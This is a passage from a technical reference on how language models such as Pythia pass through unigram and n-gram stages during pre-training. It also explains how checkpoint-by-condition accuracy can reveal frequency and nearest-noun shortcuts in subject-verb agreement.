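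Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters five times and saved 222 checkpoints from each run. The models were most similar to a unigram model around step 1,000, and then to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in that order. The text they generated changed accordingly. At step 100, 99.8 per cent of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop, and at step 1,000, 86.5 per cent of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". (These steps are much smaller than Pythia's. A thousand of them cover about 33 million tokens, which Pythia gets through in 16.)

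### Measuring the stages in 1,418 checkpoints

Michaelov and colleagues tested whether the order of learning depends on a model's architecture. They used existing models and trained 18 of their own, six for each of three architectures, all on the same text in the same order.

| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythia | Transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | The Pile |
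| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117 and 345 million | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160 million | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Mamba | State-space model | 130 million | OpenWebText |
| Parc-RWKV | Recurrent network | 169 million | OpenWebText |

PolyPythia retrains the smaller Pythia models with nine more random seeds, which change their starting parameters and the order of the training text. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier word, as Transformers do.

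The test material was a set of more than 150,000 sentences from the web, none of which occurred in the models' training text. In each sentence, Michaelov and colleagues picked one word, in fifth place or later, and recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint gave it. They then estimated the word's n-gram probability from counts in the corpus on which the model had trained. Many sequences of five words never occur even in a very large corpus, so they used a method called Stupid Backoff, which shortens the context until it finds a match:

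$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{c(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})} & \text{if } c(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i) > 0 \\[2ex] 0.4 \times S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+2} \dots w_{i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the number of times a sequence occurs. Suppose "keys to the cabinet" occurs 200 times and "are" follows it 30 times. The estimate is 30/200, or 0.15. If "are" never follows it, the method drops "keys", estimates how often "are" follows "to the cabinet", and multiplies that estimate by 0.4. The estimates don't add up to exactly one, but with this much text they work about as well as those from more careful methods. In this example, backing off also discards the subject, "keys", so a 5-gram estimate for a rare sentence may contain no information about agreement.

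The third measure was how close a word is in meaning to the words before it. For this they used fastText, a tool that represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the word's own vector and a weighted average of the vectors before it:

$$\text{similarity}(w_i) = \cos\Big(\vec{w}_i,\ \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \beta_j \vec{w}_j\Big)$$

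The weights *β* were either all equal or larger for more recent words, and the choice made little difference. The source of the vectors mattered more. Similarities from vectors trained on a large web crawl had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with word frequency, compared with about 0.35 for vectors trained on Wikipedia, so the web-based similarities were partly a measure of frequency.

In every kind of model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by the correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of the 18 specially trained models, across the three architectures, had a correlation of at least 0.93 at the same step. The stages therefore don't seem to depend on how a Transformer works, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained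 for only 4,000 steps.

### Three phases

These correlations overlap, since a frequent word also tends to have a high 5-gram probability. To separate the measures, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression at each checkpoint, after putting all the variables on the same scale:

$$\log p_{\text{model}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{unigram}} + \beta_2 \log p_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_3\, \text{similarity} + \varepsilon$$

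Each coefficient shows how strongly the model's log-probability varies with one measure when the other two stay fixed, and *ε* is whatever the three leave unexplained. The coefficients went through three phases in all the models:

1. The unigram coefficient rises sharply from about zero, and the similarity coefficient rises with it. The 5-gram coefficient does not rise, and even drops slightly below zero.
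2. The unigram coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient climbs steeply.
3. The changes slow down and the coefficients begin to settle.

So in the first phase, whatever resemblance a model has to a 5-gram model comes from word frequency.

When the unigram coefficient peaked, the three measures explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance in log-probability, depending on the model. The share then dropped sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters, and stayed at or above 50 per cent even in the largest. The results were almost the same on held-out sentences, and when the n-gram counts came from the other corpus.

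The 98 per cent figure describes models that have learned little except how common each word is. The later figure is the relevant one for a fully trained model, and it leaves room for much that three simple measures don't capture. Michaelov and colleagues note that in the last phase the fit declines most for the largest Pythia models, which by then already outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. They infer that these models are responding to more complex cues.

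### Size, and the lasting weight of frequency

Large and small models end up about equally correlated with long n-grams, but small models stay more correlated with short n-grams. In the regression, the unigram coefficient also falls less and the 5-gram coefficient rises less in small models than in large ones. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force small models to rely on simpler statistics.

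The timing is less regular. Larger Pythia models generally reach each phase in fewer steps than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two Open-GPT2 models reaches them first. The amount of text seen doesn't predict the timing any better than the number of steps. The models trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, although they saw only a quarter as much text per step. This doesn't fit easily with the compression account of Kasetty and colleagues, in which a learner gives up a simple pattern once it has seen enough data to justify a complex one. The frequency of updates relative to the amount of text also seems to matter, though the two groups of models differ in more than the amount of text per step.

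The unigram coefficient also stays above zero until the end of training. Michaelov and colleagues take this to mean that models overweight frequency, giving common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities warrant. The regression alone isn't enough to establish that this is a mistake, because a 5-gram estimate from a handful of occurrences is unreliable, and even a perfect predictor would depart from it, perhaps in the direction of word frequency. That would require comparing the models' weight on frequency with the weight that best predicts the actual text.

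Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, located the frequency information inside the network. A model's last step is to multiply its final internal vector by a matrix that has one row for each token, which gives every token a score. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, they found a single direction for that vector which yields almost exactly the unigram distribution. The direction is absent from untrained Pythia models and appears within a few hundred to a few thousand steps. It allows a prediction to be split into two factors:

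$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{unigram}}(w)^{\lambda} \times L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

The second factor is the context's contribution, and *λ* is the weight given to word frequency. Frequency counts in full when *λ* is 1 and not at all when it is 0. On Wikipedia articles, *λ* was high at the beginning of a passage and fell as the context accumulated. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the words, and jumped again where they spliced one article onto another. Larger models generally had lower values. In one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, *λ* even became negative, which means that the model gave common words a lower probability than the context factor alone would have.

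Liu and colleagues regard frequency as a sensible fallback when the context offers few clues. In subject-verb agreement, it can still tip a close decision. Suppose "is" is twice as frequent as "are", and the context factor after "The keys to the cabinet" favours "are" by 3 to 2. With *λ* at 1, the odds of "are" against "is" are 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the model wrongly chooses "is". With *λ* at 0.5, the odds are 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, so it narrowly chooses "are". If the context factor favoured "are" by 20 to 1, the frequency of "is" would not change the choice.

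### Text with nothing but n-grams in it

Correlations on ordinary text don't show what the model is responding to, because ordinary text contains word frequencies, word sequences and grammar all at once. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, proposed two tests of whether a network relies only on simple statistics. If it does, changing those statistics should change its behaviour, and removing all other structure should not harm its performance. They ran the first test only on images, and the second on both images and text. For the text, they generated samples from unigram and bigram models and gave them to Pythia checkpoints. Unigram text consists of random tokens drawn at their usual frequencies. In bigram text, each token plausibly follows the one before, but there is no further structure.

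Pythia's loss on these texts reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigram text and then for bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, most likely because the models had begun to use structure that real text has and the artificial text lacks. Later the loss fell again. Belrose and colleagues think this happened because the models had become able to infer what kind of text a passage was from its earlier part. Late checkpoints of the largest Pythia model did predict bigram text better the further they got into it.

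The loss on 3-gram and 4-gram text never rose in this way, although the loss on 3-gram text levelled off at about the same point. So the evidence for the unigram and bigram stages is stronger than the evidence for the later stages, which rests on correlations.

An n-gram is a run of adjacent words, but much of grammar involves words that aren't adjacent. Belrose and colleagues left out patterns with gaps, such as "the" followed two words later by "dog", because counting them would have taken too much memory. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a way to include them. They made imitations of a text collection, called clones, that keep only the interactions among a limited number of tokens at a time, wherever they are in the passage. To generate a clone, they used a simplified Transformer, which with *n* layers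 can represent interactions among at most $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens. Two, four and six layers therefore gave limits of 3, 9 and 33. The three-token clone of a collection of children's stories includes the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play".

Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary BERT-style model on the real stories and tested it on the clones. On the three-token clone, it hardly improved after the first 10,000 steps, and on the nine-token clone it stopped improving after about 30,000. On the 33-token clone, it was still improving at the end of training. A small GPT-style model showed the same order. They caution that their sampling method may have left unwanted correlations in the clones.

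Interactions among words are closer to the problem of agreement than n-grams are, because the link between "keys" and "are" involves two words however far apart they stand. Matching the verb to "keys" rather than "cabinet" depends on at least one more word, such as "to". If models learn interactions among few words first, the number of words the rule involves may contribute as much to its difficulty as the distance between them.

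### A bigram predictor inside the network

If models pass through a bigram stage, some trace of it might remain in the finished network. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for one in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. Without changing the trained parameters, they searched for a subset that could reproduce bigram predictions when all the others were set to zero. They kept the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. About 10 million parameters were enough for a near-maximal match, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 per cent of the parameters produced surprisals that correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.959.

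On its own this is weak evidence, because a search through a billion parameters can find a bigram predictor almost anywhere. Chang and Bergen ran the same search on versions of Pythia 1B with random parameters, this time without limiting the size of the subset:

| Version of Pythia 1B | Correlation with bigram surprisal |
|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.632 |
| Best subset of the trained model | 0.987 |
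| Best subset with random layers and trained embeddings | 0.986 |
| Best subset with everything random | 0.896 |

Most of the information appears to come from the embeddings, so Chang and Bergen do not claim that a fully trained model makes bigram predictions internally and then refines them.

Their other experiments, which removed parameters from a trained model, give stronger evidence. Without the small bigram subset, the model produced only repetitions of a single frequent token, whereas removing a random subset of the same size had almost no effect. This shows that the model needs those parameters, but not that it needs bigram predictions as such, since more of the parameters lie in the feed-forward part of the first layer than anywhere else, and every later layer works on that layer's output.

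They also searched for the subset of parameters that best reproduced the full model's predictions. When they allowed very few parameters, the subset's predictions resembled those of a bigram model more than those of the full model. In Pythia 1B, this small subset shared about 15 times as many parameters with the bigram subset as expected by chance. This is some of the most direct support for the idea that n-gram patterns take few parameters to represent, since a bigram predictor is roughly what remains when parameters are scarce. But they made parameters scarce by cutting down a trained model, and training may not work under the same constraint.

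The bigram subset also persists after the full model's predictions have moved away from bigrams. In Pythia 1B, the subset matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to bigrams. After that, an equally good match required more parameters. Chang and Bergen suggest that training may gradually repurpose some of these parameters for finer predictions.

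### When is an n-gram prediction a shortcut?

A high correlation with n-grams is compatible with several ways of making a prediction. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can give a word the same surprisal at two checkpoints for different reasons, once because the word is frequent and later because of the context. Resemblance to a bigram model can itself be mostly a matter of frequency, because a bigram log-probability is the sum of two parts:

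$$\log p(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \log p(w_i) + \log \frac{p(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}{p(w_i)}$$

The first part is the word's frequency, and only the second part depends on the preceding word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports attempts to estimate such quantities from two models' internal activity using simple regressions. Frequency was the easiest to recover, and the parts specific to word sequences were much harder.

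In a bigram stage, a model may learn which classes of words follow each other, rather than just memorise pairs of words. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained small Transformers on an artificial language in which words from four classes always come in the same order, and subclasses determine which words go together. One of these models had separated the main classes by step 24,000, but did not separate the smallest groups until step 134,000. If English is similar, a model might learn that verbs tend to follow nouns before it learns that "are" follows "cabinets".

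The measurements are also too coarse to show how well a model handles subject-verb agreement. A word that makes up 5 per cent of a text and one that occurs once in a million words differ by nearly 11 nats in log-probability. Raising the probability of "are" from 0.05 to 0.20 changes its log-probability by only 1.4 nats, and such differences affect only a small fraction of words. N-grams could therefore explain nearly all the variance in a model's predictions even if it gets most verbs right, and a model that has moved far from n-grams could still get many wrong.

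An n-gram prediction is a shortcut only where it can break a rule of grammar. Grammar does not require "the" after "of", so a model that gives "the" a high probability there because the pair is common is making an approximation, which more context will improve. After "The keys to the cabinet", subject-verb agreement requires "are" rather than "is". A model that gives "is" the higher probability because it often follows "cabinet" is using a shortcut.

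In the first few hundred steps, a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun may simply be making little use of anything before the last word. Varre and colleagues offer one reason why training might stay at that stage for a while, though their proof concerns sequences counted within a passage, not across a corpus. The error is more informative at a checkpoint that can already use earlier words, because the model could then find the subject but still follows the nearest noun. The test sentence must also place the subject outside the n-gram's window. A 5-gram model can still choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because "keys" is among the last four words. Adding "old" before "cabinet" moves "keys" out of that window.

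## How can checkpoints reveal which shortcut a model is using?

Each shortcut gets a particular set of sentences wrong, so a model's pattern of errors is evidence of which one it uses. The pattern changes during training, and checkpoints let researchers follow it. Michaelov and Arnett call their version of this disaggregation, because it reports accuracy separately for each type of test sentence instead of as one average. The procedure has four steps:

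1. List the shortcuts that a model might plausibly use, along with the correct rule.
2. Work out which answer each of them gives in every experimental condition.
3. Measure the model's accuracy in each condition at each checkpoint.
4. Look for checkpoints where the pattern of scores matches one of the predictions.

Researchers should make their predictions before looking at the scores, because anyone who sees the scores first can usually think of some heuristic that fits them. Michaelov and Arnett describe their study as exploratory and say that firm conclusions need further tests of more specific predictions.

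### Six conditions for "is" and "are"

The example from the start of this reference needs two more openings, in which no other noun comes between the subject and the verb.

| Opening of the sentence | More frequent form | Nearest noun | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key … | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinet … | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets … | is | are (wrong) | is |
| The keys … | is (wrong) | are | are |
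| The keys to the cabinet … | is (wrong) | is (wrong) | are |
| The keys to the cabinets … | is (wrong) | are | are |
| Correct | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Suppose a model starts by always choosing the more frequent form, "is", then makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, and finally follows the rule. Its average accuracy rises from 50 to 67 to 100 per cent, but its accuracy on "The key to the cabinets" starts at 100 per cent, falls to 0, and returns to 100. The model is right at first only because it always chooses "is", and its accuracy falls when it begins to use the context. Neither change is visible in the average. A model that applied the rule unreliably, getting two thirds of the sentences right in every condition, would also average 67 per cent.

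The frequency shortcut makes the opposite prediction for most other verbs. Michaelov and Arnett looked up how often verb forms occur in the Pile, Pythia's training text. "Is" occurs about 2.06 billion times and "are" 0.82 billion, but "know" occurs 131 million times and "knows" only 11 million, no doubt partly because "know" is also the infinitive. A model that always picks the more frequent form should therefore fail on plural subjects with "be" and on singular subjects with "know". A model with a general preference for singular verbs would fail on plural subjects with both.

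Six conditions can't separate every pair of candidates. A model that agreed with the first noun in the sentence would get all six right. It would get "meets" wrong in sentences such as "The senators that the skater meets are young", from *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021), because "meets" agrees with the second noun. In the table, "agree with the nearest noun" and "choose whichever form usually follows the last word" also count as the same shortcut, because the last word before the verb is always a noun. An adverb before the verb, as in "The keys now", would separate them.

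Some benchmarks combine conditions in a way that hides which shortcut a model is using. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), a model gets credit for an item only if it chooses the correct verb after both "The farmer near the clerks" and "The farmers near the clerk". This is a sensible test of the rule, because a model that always prefers one verb form gets no credit. But a model that follows the nearest noun gets no credit either. If the two versions were scored separately, the first model would get 100 per cent on one and 0 on the other, while the second would get 0 on both.

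Averaging over different grammatical tests has similar problems. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) tested ten small and medium-sized models on all 67 BLiMP sets throughout training. Within some categories, including subject-verb agreement, they found pairs of sets whose learning curves were almost mirror images, with accuracy on one rising as accuracy on the other fell.

### Which probabilities to compare

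A model's accuracy in a condition depends on how researchers define its choice. They normally compare probabilities only within a minimal pair, because a sentence's probability reflects its meaning and vocabulary as well as its grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they were not compared within pairs.

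Even within a pair, comparing whole sentences and comparing only the critical word (here the verb) can give different results. In a hypothetical example based on one from Warstadt and colleagues, a model gives "is" a probability of 0.05 after "The cats" and "are" a probability of 0.04, so the wrong verb is more probable. But "numerous" has a probability of 0.0001 after "The cats is" and 0.001 after "The cats are". This makes "The cats are numerous" eight times as probable as "The cats is numerous", so the model passes on the whole sentence because of a word that comes after the verb. Comparing only the critical word is therefore better for studying shortcuts in agreement.

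*Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) scores the critical word and the rest of the sentence, given everything before them. For a model that reads from left to right, this always gives the same result as scoring the whole sentence, because the two sentences being compared share an opening that contributes equally to both probabilities. Warstadt and colleagues found that whole-sentence and critical-word scores were broadly similar across BLiMP, but one of their models did much worse on agreement when they scored the whole sentence.

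With words such as "ever", one can compare the probability of the same word in two different contexts, such as after "No shareholders that the executives misled have" and after "The shareholders that no executives misled have". But Paape points out that if "ever" is less probable in the second context, the reason may be that the model spreads its probability over more words there, which makes many other continuations less probable too.

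Paape therefore took the model's 50 most likely three-token continuations of each opening and sorted them by whether they contained an NPI without a licensing negation of its own. The score is the log of the summed probability of the continuations with such an NPI, minus the log of the sum for the others. It measures a preference for NPIs in general, including "any" and "yet". It also depends on more decisions by the researcher, because Paape sorted the continuations by hand, with help from two other people and an AI model, and added 0.001 to zero probabilities before taking logs. That constant could matter at early checkpoints, when all 50 continuations may fall into one group.

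Researchers can also sum over verbs. Newman and colleagues distinguish two questions: whether a model can choose the right form of any verb, and whether the verbs it is likely to produce have the right form. For the first, they score each of a large set of verbs as right or wrong and take the average. For the second, they calculate the share of probability on correct forms:

$$\frac{\sum_{v} P(v_{\text{correct}} \mid c)}{\sum_{v} \big[P(v_{\text{correct}} \mid c) + P(v_{\text{wrong}} \mid c)\big]}$$

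Here *c* is the opening of the sentence and *v* ranges over the verbs. Newman and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. It scored 0.96 when they used only the few verbs in the standard test. With over a thousand verbs, the average over verbs was 0.76 and the share of probability was 0.84.

The difference matters because a model may follow the rule for some verbs and not others. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models that fill in missing words are biased towards the more frequent form when the verb is rare. A sum of probabilities gives rare verbs little weight, so it could easily miss a frequency shortcut that affects only them.

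Accuracy also hides how close a decision was. If the correct verb "are" goes from 49 to 51 per cent of the combined probability of "is" and "are" in every sentence of a condition, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 per cent although the model has hardly changed. The difference in log-probability between the two verbs is more informative because it measures the margin. A checkpoint might choose "are" after both "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", but by a smaller margin after "key". Accuracy alone would suggest that it follows the nearest noun, but the smaller margin shows that the subject already has some influence.

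### Verbs in more than one piece

Pythia's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, represents "admire" as one token but "admires" as two. The probability of "admires" is the product of the probabilities of its two tokens. In an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token has a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so "admires" is about 50,000 times less probable than "admire". The model therefore appears to prefer the more frequent form before it has learned anything about frequency. Michaelov and Arnett found an immediate preference for the one-token plural form in such verbs, which they analysed separately from verbs whose singular and plural forms are each one token.

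Trying to correct for this by taking the mean log-probability per token can introduce a larger error. Suppose a partly trained model gives "admire" a probability of 0.002. It gives the first piece of "admires" a probability of 0.001 and the second piece, given the first, 0.5, so "admires" has a probability of 0.0005, a quarter of that of "admire". But the mean log-probability is −3.8 for "admires" and −6.2 for "admire", so the mean is higher for the less probable word. Michaelov and Arnett found that after the early stages of training, the mean was always higher for the two-token form. The simplest solution is to use verbs whose two forms are each a single token.

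### Test items that an n-gram model can solve

An n-gram model may be able to solve a test item without the rule, as with some sets in BLiMP. To measure how much this matters, *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) built more than 12,000 minimal pairs for negative polarity items in 33 languages and split them by whether a 5-gram model chose the right sentence. Twelve multilingual models averaged 94.5 per cent on the pairs the 5-gram model got right and 87.7 per cent on the rest. Within each model family, the gap shrank as models got larger. In Gemma, it fell from 13.1 points in the smallest model to 2.8 in the largest.

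A model that relied entirely on 5-grams would have scored zero on the remaining pairs, so these models must use a good deal more than 5-grams. The gap doesn't prove that they use n-grams for the pairs a 5-gram model gets right. The pairs it gets wrong tend to have more words between the polarity item and its licensor, and long distances may be difficult for other reasons.

A model can answer some test items correctly by preferring the more frequent word, without using the context. Bunzeck and Zarrieß describe a BLiMP set in which the grammatical sentence always has a possessive such as "her" and the ungrammatical one has a reflexive such as "herself". In a large web corpus, "her" is about 27 times as frequent as "herself". Accuracy on this set was nearly perfect from the earliest checkpoints, which is easier to explain by a preference for common words than by a rule about sentence structure.

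### How many checkpoints, and how many runs

Checkpoints can't show a phase of training that begins and ends between two of them. Paape used eight checkpoints of one Pythia model, including steps 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000. The model treated "ever" very differently at steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the single checkpoint between them is not enough to show when or how the change happened.

The random seed is a separate source of uncertainty. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs for each of five model sizes. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was consistent across seeds, with only two outliers among the 50 runs, but individual answers were less consistent. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at around 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs with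 the same score may therefore get different questions right.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found a larger effect on sentences where a rule based on sentence structure and one based on word order give different answers. Training loss and accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence were much the same for all seeds, but on the distinguishing sentences some runs settled on one rule while others kept swinging between the two. A researcher who looked at only one run might mistake a swing for a phase of learning. Averaging over runs can also mislead, because if half of them score 100 per cent in a condition and half score 0, the mean looks like guessing.

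### Finding groups without naming them first

Breaking results down by condition can only find shortcuts that somebody has already thought of. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) instead look for predictions that improve at the same time. A smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden drops at different times for different examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues call such a drop a hidden breakthrough if it occurs where the overall loss curve is flat.

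The obvious method is to record the loss on each predicted token throughout training and group tokens with similar curves. But a single prediction may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. They therefore also divide each change in loss according to the direction in which training moved the parameters:

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_{b} \big\langle b, \nabla_\theta L(x;\theta_t)\big\rangle \, \big\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t \big\rangle$$

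Here *x* is one example, *θₜ* is the model's parameters at checkpoint *t*, and each *b* is a direction in parameter space. The last factor is how far the parameters moved in that direction between the two checkpoints, and the factor before it is how strongly the loss on *x* responds to movement in that direction. The full method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints and discards any along which the average loss did not fall over training as a whole. Adding up the contributions over time gives each example one curve per direction, and a clustering algorithm then groups the curves by shape.

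Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on three-digit addition, where they knew which skills a model needed, such as carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped predictions by ordinary loss curves, carrying accounted for at most 51 per cent of any group. With POLCA, the purest group was 97 per cent carrying. Picking the best of many groups can overstate the result, but one of the first two directions alone produced a group that was 90 per cent carrying. About 36 per cent of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, and none of the ordinary ones did.

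They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. The groups included predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In one direction, the loss on appositive noun phrases (such as "a doctor" in "my brother, a doctor, left") moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases in lists. A shortcut could produce the same kind of pattern in subject-verb agreement. When a model starts to follow the nearest noun, its loss should fall on most sentences and rise on those with a singular subject and a plural attractor.

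It is uncertain whether POLCA would find that group. Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled their groups mainly by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it, and those four tokens would often not include the subject. A person would still have to work out what the examples had in common. The method also needs much more frequent checkpoints than Pythia offers for most of its training; the addition experiment used one every 20 steps. Computing the directions the method uses also takes a lot of computation in large models.

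### Changing the data or the network

Scores that match a prediction don't show how a model arrives at its answers. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether their models behaved like n-gram models or had a more general ability to use gradually longer contexts. Warstadt and colleagues caution that a high score on agreement doesn't prove that a model has a general concept of number, and they suggest testing the model on invented words.

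Changing the training text can also help identify the shortcut. If a model chooses "are" after "The key to the cabinets" because it has learned the sequence "cabinets are", removing that sequence from the text should weaken the error, whereas a general tendency to follow the nearest noun should survive the change. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (2020) tried a broader intervention, training LSTMs with a penalty that discouraged them from using n-gram patterns. With a moderate penalty, accuracy rose from 67 to 74 per cent on sentences like "The author the guards like laughs" and stayed at 100 per cent on simple ones. This suggests that n-gram patterns had contributed to the errors. A penalty twice as large reduced accuracy even on simple sentences to 76 per cent, so the same patterns, or something else the penalty damaged, also supported correct answers.

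Researchers can also intervene inside a trained network using activation patching. They run the model on two sentences that differ in one word and copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other. If the model's choice of verb changes, that choice depends on information carried by that part of the network. *Beyond Patching* (2026) searches for the parts of a network responsible for a task, using pairs such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire", which differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers could study the nearest-noun shortcut by changing "ministers" instead.

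*Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) divided an LSTM's predictions into contributions from different parts of the input, for each combination of singular and plural subject and attractor. It found that the network relied heavily on a default choice of number. When the default happened to be correct, accuracy alone could not have shown whether the network was relying on it or attending to the subject.

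Such methods are most useful at checkpoints where the model gets all six conditions right. Part of the network may still pass on the number of the nearest noun while other parts outweigh it. If so, disabling those other parts should bring back the errors on "The key to the cabinets".

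## What shortcuts appear in subject-verb agreement?

Early in training, language models use at least two shortcuts for agreement. They first give the more frequent form of a verb the higher probability, whatever the subject is. Then they start to make the verb agree with the noun just before it. Michaelov and Arnett found both shortcuts in the same models, a few hundred training steps apart. Earlier studies had found signs of each, but only in fully trained networks, where their effects are mixed together.

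### Agreement tests on finished networks

In 2016 Linzen and colleagues found evidence that a network can use more than the nearest noun to predict a verb's number. With four attractors between subject and verb, their network was wrong in 17.6 per cent of sentences, while one given only the nouns was wrong in up to 84 per cent. The improvement must have come from the other words, especially function words such as "that". With a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2 per cent when there was no relative clause, 9.9 per cent when a word such as "that" introduced one, and 25 per cent when nothing introduced it, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". The network also made some errors when there was no plural noun. It predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", apparently because "drives" can also be a plural noun.

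Their language model, which learned only to predict the next word, did much worse, getting 6.8 per cent of verbs wrong overall, more than the network that saw only nouns. Size seemed to help little. On sentences with one attractor, a Google language model with about a billion parameters got 28.5 per cent of verbs wrong, and their own far smaller model got 32.6 per cent wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough for learning agreement. Transformers have since overturned that conclusion. Millière cites a test in which BERT's accuracy did not noticeably drop even with several attractors, although BERT has the advantage of also reading the words after the verb.

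Marvin and Linzen reported separate scores for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The figures below show how often their LSTM and their human participants chose the right final verb ("laughs" or "laugh") in one of the hardest constructions.

| Opening of the sentence | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes … | 83% | 96% |
| The author that the ministers like … | 51% | 90% |
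| The authors that the minister likes … | 18% | 77% |
| The authors that the ministers like … | 50% | 80% |

The LSTM's four scores do not look like guessing, even though they average 50.5 per cent. A model that always chose the singular would score 100, 100, 0 and 0, and one that followed the nearest noun would score 100, 0, 0 and 100. A model that did each of these a third of the time and guessed the rest of the time would never use the agreement rule, yet it would score 83, 50, 17 and 50, within about a point of the LSTM's scores.

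That calculation describes the scores, but the network may work differently. Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences, and they mention that the LSTM typically gave the grammatical word a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Part of the pattern may therefore come from elsewhere in the sentence. Still, they interpreted the errors similarly, as attraction combined with a default preference for singular verbs.

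### The first few hundred steps of Pythia

Michaelov and Arnett followed such scores through training in PolyPythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. Some of their sentences came from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and have the form "The athlete knows" or "The athlete near the bikes knows". Others came from a 1992 psychology experiment by Bock and Cutting and use only "is" and "are". Those sentences all contained a prepositional phrase, which Michaelov and Arnett deleted to make simpler versions.

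The table shows how accuracy changed in each condition during the first two phases.

| Subject | Noun in between | "is" or "are" | Other verbs, such as "knows" or "know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | None | High from the start | Low, then rises |
| Singular | Singular | High from the start | Low, then rises |
| Singular | Plural | High, then falls | Low |
| Plural | None | Low, then rises | High from the start |
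| Plural | Singular | Low | High, then falls |
| Plural | Plural | Low, then rises | High from the start |

For "is" and "are", the changes came between about steps 128 and 512. In a third phase, accuracy improved in all six conditions. The earlier changes are difficult to see in the average over conditions, which hardly moved, and in some cases fell, until somewhere between steps 256 and 512.

The strongest evidence for the frequency shortcut is that the two right-hand columns show opposite patterns. We would expect this if models favoured the more common form of each verb, because the singular is more common for "be" and the plural is more common for all the other verbs in the study.

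The counts for individual verbs also fit this, though less closely. The preference for "stimulate" over "stimulates" was much weaker than for other verbs, and "stimulate" is only 2.2 times as frequent as "stimulates" in the training text, the smallest ratio in the study. "Know" is 12 times as frequent as "knows". But "is" is only 2.5 times as frequent as "are", and the early models almost always preferred it. This may be because "is" appears so often in training. If the words are spread evenly and training goes through the text about once, a model has been trained on "is" 1.8 million times by step 128 and on "stimulates" only about 600 times.

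The fall in accuracy for "The key to the cabinets" fits the nearest-noun shortcut, but Michaelov and Arnett describe this phase more cautiously, as sensitivity to the preceding word. The models may only have learned that "are" often follows "cabinets". The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia best predicted artificial bigram text somewhere between training steps 64 and 256, shortly before or during this phase.

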